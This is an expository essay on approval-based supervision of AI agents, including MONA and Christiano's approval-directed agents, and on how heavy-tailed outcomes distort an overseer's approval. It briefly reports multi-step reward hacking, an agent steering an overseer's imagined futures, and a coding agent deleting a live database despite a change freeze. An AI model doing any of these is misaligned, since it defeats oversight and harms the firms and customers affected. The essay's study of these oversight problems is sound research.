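# Heavy-tailed consequences and the breakdown of expected-value judgment

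## What an overseer's approval is meant to estimate

Approval-based supervision trains AI agents by rewarding each action according to a judgment of how well it will turn out. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as writing and testing a program or moving a company's records from one database to another. The overseer, which can be a person, a group or an AI model, judges each proposed action and gives it a score, called the approval. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and shifts towards those that received higher rewards. The reward usually depends on an action's results, such as whether a program passed its tests, but in approval-based supervision the overseer scores the action without seeing its results.

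An approval score is therefore a forecast and can be wrong like any other. Some actions are a bad idea even though they nearly always succeed, because the rare failure does more harm than all the successes do good, while others nearly always fail but are well worth trying because the rare success is so valuable. An overseer who scores such actions by how they usually turn out will train the agent to take the wrong ones.

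### Why train on a prediction

The most obvious problem with judging by results is the wait. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce published machine-learning research. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they concluded was too long for reinforcement learning on whole attempts. They also note that rewards are sparse and vary a great deal between attempts, and that with hundreds of actions behind each reward, it is hard to tell which action deserves the credit. They instead stopped attempts at a time limit, raised the limit from one stage of training to the next, and had a second AI model grade whatever code existed by then. This works because a model can grade unfinished code, but six weeks into a drug trial or a change of suppliers, there may be nothing comparable to grade.

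Results also teach little for the work that goes into them. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield for models of the generation of OpenAI's o1 at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. The same complaint runs through the research on long tasks generally. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers and found that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers respond by manufacturing feedback for the steps in between. (A single annotator sorted the papers, largely by rule, so the survey is better evidence of where the field is heading than of how far it has got.)

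Some results are also too harmful to wait for. An agent that learns only from results can discover that a certain command sometimes destroys a customer database only after destroying one.

Results can also mislead because of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Reward hacking becomes hard to spot over many steps, because an agent can take early actions that look harmless but set up a reward much later. Judging each action by what the overseer expects of it removes the reward for such preparation, unless the overseer can see why the preparation is a good idea.

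### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. *Approval directed agents*, Arbital's online copy of his essay, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur relies on predictions, Hugh seldom has to rate anything, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Arthur can also predict the ratings Hugh would give if he had more time and help than he really does.

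Christiano openly acknowledges a drawback of this arrangement. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so his decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. If they play chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* later reduces the rule to one quantity, the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider the action a good one. That statement of the rule does not define what "good" should mean for an action with several possible outcomes.

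Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training objective at Google DeepMind and acknowledge Christiano's essay as a forerunner. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that makes this sum as large as possible:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward for whatever the action achieves at once. Co-author David Lindner told Daniel Filan in an interview that this term is often zero in the middle of a plan, because the plan hasn't produced any results yet. The second term, rᴬ, is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimization is called "myopic" because nothing that happens at later steps affects the reward for the current one, and the approval is called "non-myopic" because the overseer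 looks ahead on the agent's behalf.

The overseer must choose rᴬ without observing what the action led to, because scoring observed consequences brings back the agent's incentive to engineer them. In three small test environments, the method prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced.

In the middle of a plan, then, nearly all of the agent's reward is one person's or one model's opinion about the future, and training can teach the agent about next month only through that opinion. Heath (2026) gives a small illustration in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. When approval came from a learned model, his agent still did not cheat, but it did the intended task in 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the difference to too little training.

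### Three numbers an overseer might report

The objective that MONA modifies makes it fairly clear what the overseer should estimate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its immediate reward plus the expected sum of its later rewards, usually discounted for delay. MONA replaces that expected sum with the overseer's approval. If approval is to do the same job, it should be an expected value too, meaning the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability. It should also be a difference, because the overseer judges how much an action improves prospects, so an action no better than leaving things alone scores zero.

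An overseer asked how good an action is may well judge only how good its most likely outcome is. Filan put to Lindner an objection by Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, that helps explain why. On Ngo's account, a person who approves an action imagines the future that would follow and scores it. Ngo worried that an agent might learn to steer what the person imagines. A simpler problem is that, even if no one is scheming, a person who imagines one future will tend to imagine a likely one and so leave out a 1-in-2,000 event.

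The third number is the realized outcome, meaning what happened after one action. Under MONA, the overseer may not use it to judge that action. It still matters here because people will be tempted to check the approval against it afterwards.

Often the choice between the three makes little difference. Suppose an agent proposes to tidy up a piece of software, and the savings from such jobs follow a bell curve centred on $10,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000. The expected value and the most likely outcome are both $10,000, and the realized outcome lies between $8,000 and $12,000 about 95% of the time. The agent learns much the same thing whichever of these the overseer has in mind.

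In an example from Christiano's essay, the action with the highest expected rating is not the one with the best expected outcome. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur drives. He has chosen the action most likely to be best, but that can differ from the best action given what he knows. If the detour means a loss of 1 unit and a collapse means a loss of 1,000, crossing has an expected loss of 10 units, and the detour is clearly better. Christiano suggests two fixes and would probably use both. Hugh can rate the choice by what was knowable beforehand, so that crossing gets a high rating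 only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Or he can make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for a wrong crossing and a small penalty for needless caution.

Both repairs assume that someone has thought of the 1% chance of collapse. In the example, Arthur has. When an overseer must supply the forecast, as under MONA, the overseer has to think of it.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

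The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part, whether losses or gains. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, describe heavy tails informally as extreme events that are commoner than one would expect. More exactly, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme outcomes become rarer more slowly than exponentially as they grow in size. The best-known kind is the power-law tail, in which the probability P that an outcome X exceeds a large size x follows

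P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α, the tail index, sets how fast the extremes thin out. A lower α means a heavier tail.

A power-law tail differs greatly from an exponential tail even over a modest range. Suppose that 1 failure in 100 costs more than $1 million. If costs follow an exponential distribution, 1 in 10,000 costs more than $2 million and 1 in 100 million costs more than $4 million. If they follow a power law with α = 1.5, the figures are 1 in 283 and 1 in 800, which makes a $4 million failure likely enough to plan for.

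Heavy tails matter for approval because they can pull the average far above the most likely outcome. The simplest power law, the Pareto distribution, follows the formula exactly from some smallest value upward, and that smallest value is always the most likely one. With α = 3, the average is 1.5 times the smallest value, and about 30% of outcomes exceed the average. With α = 1.1, the average is 11 times the smallest value, and only about 7% of outcomes exceed it. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite. An overseer who reports the most likely value would give the same answer in all of these cases.

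Single results are no better a guide. According to IEEE's *Heavily-tailed distribution*, the largest observation in a heavy-tailed sample is often about as large as all the others combined, and averages converge slowly. If a handful of past results happens not to include a very large one, their average will be far too low.

Nair and colleagues hold that the Pareto distribution is at least as prominent as the bell curve and point to hundreds of applications across the sciences. This is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that the consequences of a given agent's actions are heavy-tailed, but it does not establish that they are, and for much routine work they probably are not.

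### A migration and a research project

Two invented cases, one with a rare loss and one with a rare gain, make the gap easy to compute.

In the first case, an agent proposes to migrate a firm's data to a cheaper system. The migration saves $10,000 but has a 1-in-2,000 chance of a failure that costs $40 million on average. The expected loss from failure is $40 million ÷ 2,000, or $20,000, so the migration's expected value is about minus $10,000, even though 99.95% of such migrations succeed.

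In the second, an agent proposes a research project that costs $100,000 and has a 1-in-200 chance of yielding $60 million. That chance is worth $300,000, so the project's net expected value is $200,000, even though 99.5% of such projects fail.

| | Expected value | Most likely outcome | Realized outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data migration | about −$10,000 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 in 99.95% of cases; otherwise a loss of about $40 million |
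| Research project | +$200,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 in 99.5% of cases; otherwise a gain of about $60 million |

Here, a catastrophe or a windfall is a rare outcome, bad or good, that is large enough to change the sign of an action's expected value. The failed migration is a catastrophe and the successful project is a windfall. The sign matters because the agent can also do nothing and score zero. If the overseer reports most likely outcomes, the agent learns to run every migration and turn down every project. Over 2,000 migrations, the firm saves $20 million but can expect one failure, which costs $40 million. Over 200 projects, it forgoes an expected $60 million to save $20 million.

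A gamble with two possible results has no tail index. The index describes the distribution of failure costs that were averaged to get the $40 million. Some of those failures may waste an afternoon, and a few may end the firm. If their costs followed a power law with α at or below 1, the average would not be finite and the calculation would be invalid.

The calculation is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities. At a failure rate of 1 in 4,000 the migration breaks even, and at 1 in 5,000 the overseer ought to approve it, but probably no one can tell 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 5,000 by intuition. The project leaves more room for error, since it stays worthwhile until the chance of success drops below 1 in 600, but judging that still requires telling one very small probability from another.

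Going back to results would not solve this. An agent that learns from results has about a 61% chance of seeing 1,000 migrations in a row succeed, and it would then be rewarded every time without any warning of the failure. The result of one migration carries about 0.006 of a bit on average, because success was nearly certain. Approval has an advantage in principle, because an overseer who knows about the 1-in-2,000 failure can account for it in the score of the first migration, which no single result could do.

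Overseers may not do so, however, and Christiano's essay treats their mistakes as less serious than these cases suggest. It argues that approval-directed agents fail gracefully: if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes half-hearted rather than hostile, and somebody soon notices. That seems fair as a claim about hostility. But if an overseer overlooks the chance of a failed migration, the agent will appear to perform well about 2,000 times on average before the mistake comes to light. With the project, the mistake may never come to light, because nobody sees the $60 million that an untried idea would have brought.

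Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can forgo some gains. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which baffled expert players but later proved brilliant. An agent under MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. The research project is a different kind of loss, because the overseer can understand every step of the plan, correctly predict that it will fail, and still give it the wrong score.

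Anyone who sets up or assesses this kind of supervision needs to know when an overseer's approval fails to account for rare, costly failures, and whether better questions can correct this. A question that reminds the overseer of a possible $40 million failure may also make it seem more likely than 1 in 2,000.

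## Finding out whether rare outcomes dominate an action's expected value

An overseer can safely ignore rare outcomes for much of what an agent does. Renaming files or drafting a memo has little chance of ruining or enriching anyone, and checking every action for possible disasters takes effort. The overseer therefore first needs to find out whether rare outcomes contribute enough to an action's expected value to change its score. Checks that need only a description of the action should come first, because they work even when nobody has yet seen a rare outcome, whereas checks on past cases need a fair number of rare outcomes.

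### Signs in how damage or gain builds up

The clearest warning sign is harm that causes more harm. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) contrasts car accidents, which add up, with infections, which multiply because each one can cause others. An agent that sends one customer the wrong refund has made a mistake like a car accident. If it writes a faulty refund rule that other programs copy, the mistake spreads more like an infection.

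A little algebra explains why spreading damage tends to have a heavy tail. Suppose that a fault does damage D₀ at first, and that the damage grows at a rate g until someone notices after a time T, so that it reaches D = D₀·e^(gT). If staff are equally likely to notice the fault in any hour, however long it has been running, T follows an exponential distribution with some rate λ, and

P(D > x) = P(T > ln(x/D₀)/g) = (x/D₀)^(−λ/g)

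This is a power law with tail index α = λ/g. Taleb and colleagues give a version in which the growth rate varies instead of the time. If the damage doubles every hour and staff take 72 minutes on average to notice, α is about 1.2. If they take 87 minutes, α falls to 1, and the average damage is infinite unless something else stops the growth. With the same delays, damage that grew by a steady $1,000 an hour would have only an exponential tail. An assessor who knows roughly how fast a fault can spread and how quickly staff catch faults can therefore estimate α without records of past disasters. The estimate will be too pessimistic if large faults are easier to notice than small ones, as they often are.

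Damage can also spread through parts that depend on each other. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, simulated IT systems of 300 components. They gave one component a random cost overrun and passed the same overrun on to every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those. They drew the initial overruns evenly from a fixed range, yet over 5,000 runs the largest project totals roughly followed a power law. But they had given one component in each system 25 links and another 75, and they assumed that overruns never shrink as they spread. The simulation shows that dependence can produce a heavy tail, but it isn't evidence that dependence usually does so.

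Gains can multiply in the same ways. A useful program costs almost nothing to copy, and one discovery can make several others possible.

The assessor should also check whether anything caps the possible loss. An agent that can spend $500 and affect nothing else cannot lose much more than $500, however badly it behaves. If there is a cap, the assessor should find out what enforces it. A backup, for example, does not limit the damage if the agent can delete the backup too.

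### How much of the average the worst cases carry

Suppose these signs point to a power law. For a Pareto distribution whose smallest value is m, the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α. Setting that chance equal to q gives the threshold that only a fraction q of cases exceed:

t = m·q^(−1/α)

When α is above 1, the average of all cases is αm/(α−1). The cases above t follow a Pareto distribution that starts at t, so their average is αt/(α−1). They make up a fraction q of all cases and contribute q·αt/(α−1) to the overall average. Dividing by that average gives

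share of the average from the top fraction q = q·t/m = q^((α−1)/α)

| Tail index α | Share of the average from the top 1% of cases | Median case as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 84% |
| 2 | 10% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 17% |

In the migration example, failures cost $40 million on average. If those costs follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, the cheapest failure costs about $6.7 million and the median failure about $11.9 million. Only 12% of failures cost more than the average. The worst 1% cost more than $309 million each and account for about 46% of the average cost.

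An overseer who knows the exact failure rate might still get the sign of the expected value wrong by picturing a typical failure. Multiplying that failure's $11.9 million loss by 1 in 2,000 gives an expected loss of about $5,900, which makes the migration look worth about $4,000 instead of minus $10,000.

An overseer could make the same mistake with the research project, whose successes yield $60 million on average. If the yields have the same tail index, the median success yields about $17.8 million, and an overseer who uses that figure would value the project at about minus $11,000 instead of $200,000.

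### Checks on past cases

Where a record of past losses or gains exists, four checks are in common use. Flyvbjerg and colleagues supply a good set of data to try them on. They collected the estimated and actual costs of 4,677 IT projects that firms and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and divided actual cost by estimated cost. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8 and the largest ratio was 280. (That project was a small workflow job with a budget of $1,500, which ended up costing $425,000.)

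**A log-log plot of exceedances** shows the fraction of cases larger than each size x, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α, because log P = log C − α·log x, while an exponential tail curves downward. The IT overruns lie close to a straight line above a ratio of about 2, but those above 10 lie higher than the line, so the far tail is heavier than the line implies.

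However, a straight line by itself is weak evidence of a power law. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, can also look straight over a wide range. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, points out that the lognormal behaves like a bell curve when its spread is small and much like a power law when its spread is large. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the two and found that the lognormal fitted their data significantly worse than the power law. They could not reject the power law, but this does not confirm it.

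A mean excess plot shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which the cases above u exceed it. For an exponential distribution, this average is the same at every threshold. For a Pareto distribution, it is u/(α−1), which rises in a straight line. With α = 1.2 it is 5u, so a failure that has already cost $10 million will cost another $50 million on average. Each point at the right-hand end of the plot averages only a handful of cases, so one large case can tilt the line. If α is 1 or below, the true mean excess is infinite, but the plot will still show a finite value at every threshold.

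**The largest case's share of the total.** Flyvbjerg and colleagues have actual costs in dollars for 3,835 projects. The most expensive cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the total. If costs were exponentially distributed, the largest would typically account for about 0.2%. This check needs no plotting, but a low share offers little reassurance. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) shows that the share held by the top cases in a sample tends to fall below the true share. The bias is worse for heavier tails, and for very heavy ones it remains significant even in very large samples.

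**The Hill estimator.** This turns the tail into a number. The assessor picks a cutoff u, takes the k cases above it, and calculates

α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

If the tail is a power law, the logarithm of x/u averages 1/α above the cutoff, so the formula inverts that average. The standard error is about α/√k. With 30 tail cases and a true α of 1.2, estimates will range from about 0.8 to 1.6, so an assessor could not tell whether α exceeds 1, which it must for the average outcome to be finite. Distinguishing 1.2 from 1 with 95% confidence takes about 140 tail cases. Even if every migration failure counted as a tail case, collecting 140 would take 280,000 migrations.

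The choice of cutoff can matter more than the number of cases. With a cutoff at a cost ratio of 1, Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data give a tail index of 2.2. The best-fitting cutoff, at 2, gives 1.3. (They report 3.2 and 2.3 because their exponent describes the density of the distribution and is one higher than the tail index.) With cutoffs between about 7 and 19, the index falls below 1. By the share formula, the top 1% of tail cases account for 8% of the tail's average at an index of 2.2 and 35% at 1.3. Below 1, the tail has no finite average, so the formula doesn't apply. An assessor should calculate the tail index at several cutoffs and distrust any conclusion that holds at only one of them.

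All four checks give stronger evidence for a heavy tail than against one, because a single enormous loss can rule out a thin tail, while a long run of ordinary losses is consistent with either. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the example of Argentina's stock market, where a one-day fall in August 2019 made the tail look much heavier than all the earlier data had suggested.

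The IT data probably understate the problem. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and firms with bad overruns had less reason to agree. The data also leave out abandoned projects. But people ran these projects, and a cost ratio doesn't measure the harm an agent does. The data show only that cost overruns have a heavy tail in a line of work close to what firms now give to agents.

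### What a clean record leaves out

A firm that has run the migration many times may have no failures to plot at all. With a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, that is what it should expect:

| Migrations run | Chance that none has failed | Failure rate that would give a clean record 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 1 in 67 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 1 in 334 |
| 6,000 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 4,000 |

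The firm would need about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. To be confident that the failure rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 4,000, it would need about 12,000 runs without a failure. A record of 1,000 clean runs is compatible with a failure rate twelve times the break-even rate, though people tend to find such a record more reassuring than it should be.

The first failure may also mislead. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the migration is worthwhile if failures cost less than $20 million on average. With α = 1.2, 73% of failures cost less than that, so there is about a three-in-four chance that an overseer who knew the failure rate and took the first failure as typical would keep approving migrations. The worst 1% of failures account for nearly half the total cost, but the firm would have to run about 200,000 migrations on average to see one.

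A sample average is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true expected value when averaged over all possible samples. But when rare, large gains dominate the expected value, most samples give an average that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high. Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and has a 1 in 200 chance of yielding $60 million, so that its expected value is a gain of $200,000. About 61% of firms that try 100 such projects will have no successes, lose an average of $100,000 per project, and conclude that the projects are a waste of money. A firm with exactly one success will see an average gain of $500,000, well above the true value.

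When the rare outcomes are losses, the same lopsidedness makes actions look too good. Most samples of migrations underestimate the losses from failure and so overestimate the value of migrating. An overseer who judges actions by their average past results will therefore usually undervalue those with rare gains and overvalue those with rare losses.

Taleb and colleagues state that the sample average of a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with α of about 1.13 needs 10^14 observations to become as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. This value of α corresponds roughly to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land.

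That figure depends on the strong assumptions that the draws are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. It measures error by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the sample average and the true one. It also depends on how equal initial spread is defined for the two distributions. Taleb's book, which he and his colleagues cite for the figure, has a table for stable distributions, the family that sums of very heavy-tailed quantities approach. At α = 1.125, the table lists 1.86 × 10^14, but the text beside it has 10^11. The table's values follow from giving both distributions the same scale parameter.

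In his 2018 paper, Taleb instead gives single draws the same mean absolute deviation and uses an approximation to get a figure of more than 10^9 for a similar Pareto distribution. Applying that condition to the stable distributions, where the error shrinks as n^(1/α−1), gives 30^4.5, or about 4.4 million. So the exact number is not very reliable, but even 4.4 million failures are far more than anyone will record.

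The requirement also drops very quickly as the tail gets lighter, from 1.88 million observations at α = 1.25 to 737 at α = 1.5 in the same table. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating anything with α of 2.5 or below as impossible to forecast in practice. That seems too strict for a large insurer with thousands of past claims, though it is about right for a single firm, which would need some 1.5 million migrations to collect 737 failures. They advise studying the tail index instead of the average. They took nine random samples of 30 pandemics from a set of 72 and got fairly stable slopes on log-log plots, even though the average of the same data was useless.

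### What public records of agent incidents can establish

When one firm sees too few failures, it is natural to pool failures from many firms. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents from 2022 to September 2026. Someone was actually harmed in 184 of them, and most of the rest are demonstrations by researchers that an attack would work. In one recorded event, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running software, reportedly deleted a live company database in July 2025, despite a freeze on changes and repeated instructions not to make any.

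These records are good evidence of how agents fail. In 92 of them no attacker was involved, and in 87 of those the agent did real harm, for example by running destructive commands or publishing something nobody had asked it to publish. An assessor deciding whether an agent's migration could destroy data need not treat the risk as theoretical.

The registry is of little use for judging severity, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Too few sources reported financial losses for them to analyse the size of those losses. Each event has one record, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a mishap with one victim. No one knows how many agent runs went smoothly, which rules out calculating a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

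Other collections have similar gaps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares two large incident databases and finds 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one and 16 in the other, but only six in both. This overlap is not a reliable basis for estimating how many incidents are missing. The usual method, which biologists use when they catch, tag and recatch fish, would assume that incidents enter the two databases independently, but both rely largely on what reaches the public.

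The MIT AI Incident Tracker, another database, does rate severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) correctly treats these ratings as ranks. A 5 is worse than a 4, but nobody can tell from the ratings whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, and the tail index depends on that ratio.

Insurers have the strongest reason to want better figures on losses caused by agents, but so far they use figures from related fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its assumed loss sizes against known cyber and software losses, which range from small customer disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems. It does not claim to estimate how often agents cause such losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are growing,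 and that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed. This prediction is reasonable, but no public data confirm it yet. For now, an assessor has to rely mostly on the structural signs and on records from neighbouring fields.

### Extrapolating to outcomes nobody has seen

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events larger than any on record. Its central result is that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which cases exceed a high threshold u follow approximately one formula:

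P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with α = 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative value means there is a largest possible outcome. An analyst fits σ and ξ to moderately bad cases, then uses the fit to estimate the chance of terrible ones. Taleb and colleagues mention that the Netherlands uses this method to design dykes for floods worse than any on record.

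Suppose an insurer has the costs of 50 failed migrations and the true α is 1.2. About 1 failure in 50 costs more than $174 million. To estimate the cost that only 1 in 1,000 exceeds, the insurer multiplies $174 million by 20^(1/α), which gives $2.1 billion. But a Hill estimate of α from 50 cases could easily fall anywhere between 0.87 and 1.53, which would put the insurer's answer anywhere between $1.2 billion and $5.5 billion. Even an estimate this imprecise is much better than assuming that no failure will ever cost more than the worst one so far.

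An assessor who has no failures to fit can use near misses. Suppose that 1 migration in 50 corrupts some data, and that the backup fails to restore it 1 time in 40. Multiplying these rates gives the 1-in-2,000 failure rate. A firm that has run 1,000 migrations will have had about 20 cases of corruption, enough to estimate roughly how often it happens. But there is about a 60% chance that the backup restored the data in all 20 cases, so the firm can learn almost nothing more about disasters from the near misses alone than it could from the clean record.

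They become useful when the firm can test the remaining safeguard separately. If it deliberately corrupts copies of its data and tries to restore them from the backup, about 120 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the backup fail at least once. It would take 6,000 real migrations to reach the same chance.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the two faults are independent. If corruption in the data also tends to reach the backup, the true risk is much higher than the product. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* shows the same assumption at work. It describes ways to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic without having to find an example of it. In its illustration, catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 10^(−40), which is far too small to measure by sampling.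 But if the features tend to activate together, the real figure could be many orders of magnitude higher. The Center reports that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, an established technique that samples dangerous cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, come closest to testing whether extrapolation works for AI systems. A language model that refuses a dangerous request usually still has some chance of complying, which might be one in 10,000. That probability is a kind of near miss that a pass-or-fail test would overlook. Jones and colleagues measured it for each of 100 to 1,000 requests, took the ten highest values, and transformed them so that, under extreme value theory, they should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They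 then extended the line to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 requests.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 72% of the extreme value method's predictions came within a factor of ten of the truth, and 34% were too low. Another method fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, so the ordinary cases determined its estimate of the tail. Its predictions were too low 72% of the time. When predicting how often a model would meet a request that reliably produced bad behaviour, it was typically wrong by a factor of about 10,000 with 1,000 test requests, compared with a factor of about six for the extreme value method.

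An assessor could apply this to the migration by running the agent repeatedly on copies of the data and measuring how likely it is to issue a destructive command. But a sixfold error would be enough to reverse the decision. Jones and colleagues also drew their test requests from the same source as the later ones, and never predicted more than a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. A firm that moves its agent to a new kind of database no longer meets those conditions. The method also forecasts only how often something bad will happen, so a good record would not show that it can predict how bad the outcome will be.

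### The objection that real losses have a limit

A sceptic may object that every loss is finite. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, and a database holds a limited number of records, so a power law that fits moderate failures must overstate the worst ones. On this view, the alarming figures come from including losses too large to occur.

Real losses have an upper limit, so none has an infinite average, but whether the limit changes the decision depends on where it lies. Suppose that no failed migration can cost more than $1 billion. With α = 1.2, the average cost of a failure drops from $40 million to about $28 million, and the migration's expected value rises from minus $10,000 to about minus $4,000. The migration is still not worth doing, and the worst 1% of failures still account for 23% of the average cost. The overseer should approve the migration only if the limit is below about $86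 million, roughly seven times the median cost of a failure. The research project remains worthwhile unless something limits the value of a success to less than about $31 million.

When α is 1 or below, a limit makes the average finite but also largely determines it, so an overseer with only a vague idea of the limit can estimate the average only roughly. It also matters whose losses count. Bankruptcy limits what a firm's owners can lose, but the customers whose records have vanished bear the rest, so the overseer's score should include the customers' losses unless someone has decided otherwise.

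The sceptic's argument is most useful as advice about how to design the action. If the firm moves one department's data at a time and checks each before starting the next, it may be able to bring the largest possible loss below $86 million. Engineers can verify a limit like that directly, without estimating a tail index from failures that have not happened yet.

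## Predicting how overseers will treat a rare outcome

An overseer who reads in a risk assessment that a migration has a 1-in-2,000 chance of failure will probably give that failure too much weight, while one who has watched several hundred migrations go smoothly will probably give it too little, or none. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. An assessor who wants to correct an overseer's approval needs to know where the overseer's information came from, because a correction that improves one of these overseers' judgment would worsen the other's.

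Here, an outcome's weight is its influence on someone's decision, expressed as if it were a probability. If a person responds to a 1% chance of a loss the way someone maximizing expected value would respond to a 5% chance, they give that loss a weight of 5%. Researchers infer weights from people's choices, so a person can overweight an outcome without overestimating its probability. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choices under risk, holds that people generally overweight rare outcomes, which would explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. For decades, though, nearly all the evidence came from experiments in which researchers told participants the odds.

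### The same gambles, described and sampled

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning directly. The experiment gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it. They could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

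| Gamble with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose the gamble when described | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
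| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |

The top row resembles the migration. Twice as many students risked the rare loss after sampling as after reading the odds, although the gamble was slightly worse on average than the sure loss. The fifth row resembles the research project. The rare gain made the gamble the better option on average, but only 3 of the 25 students who sampled it chose it. All six differences are in the direction the gap predicts, and only the one in the last row is small enough to be explained by chance.

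Neither group chose better in every row. In the second and third rows, students who sampled chose the option with the higher expected value more often, because those who read the odds gave too much weight to a 20% chance of winning nothing or of losing nothing.

The students who sampled made a median of only 15 draws for each problem, split about evenly between the two buttons. In the fourth row, 18 of the 25 never saw the gain of 32. The draws each student saw strongly affected their choice. Of the 19 who saw the gain less often than expected from its probability, one chose the gamble, compared with four of the other six. In the top row, where the rare outcome was a loss, all 12 students who saw it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

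Students also seemed to give more weight to their later draws. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, the averages from the earlier half predicted 59% of final choices and those from the later half predicted 75%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this habit would reduce its influence even in a large sample.

Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare. Even the rarest outcome they tested was 50 times as likely as the failed migration.

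### How large the gap is

Many other researchers have since repeated the experiment with their own gambles. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled the original data from 80 sets of results, with 4,400 people making about 45,000 choices after sampling. Some of the sets also included choices made from descriptions, which added another 31,000.

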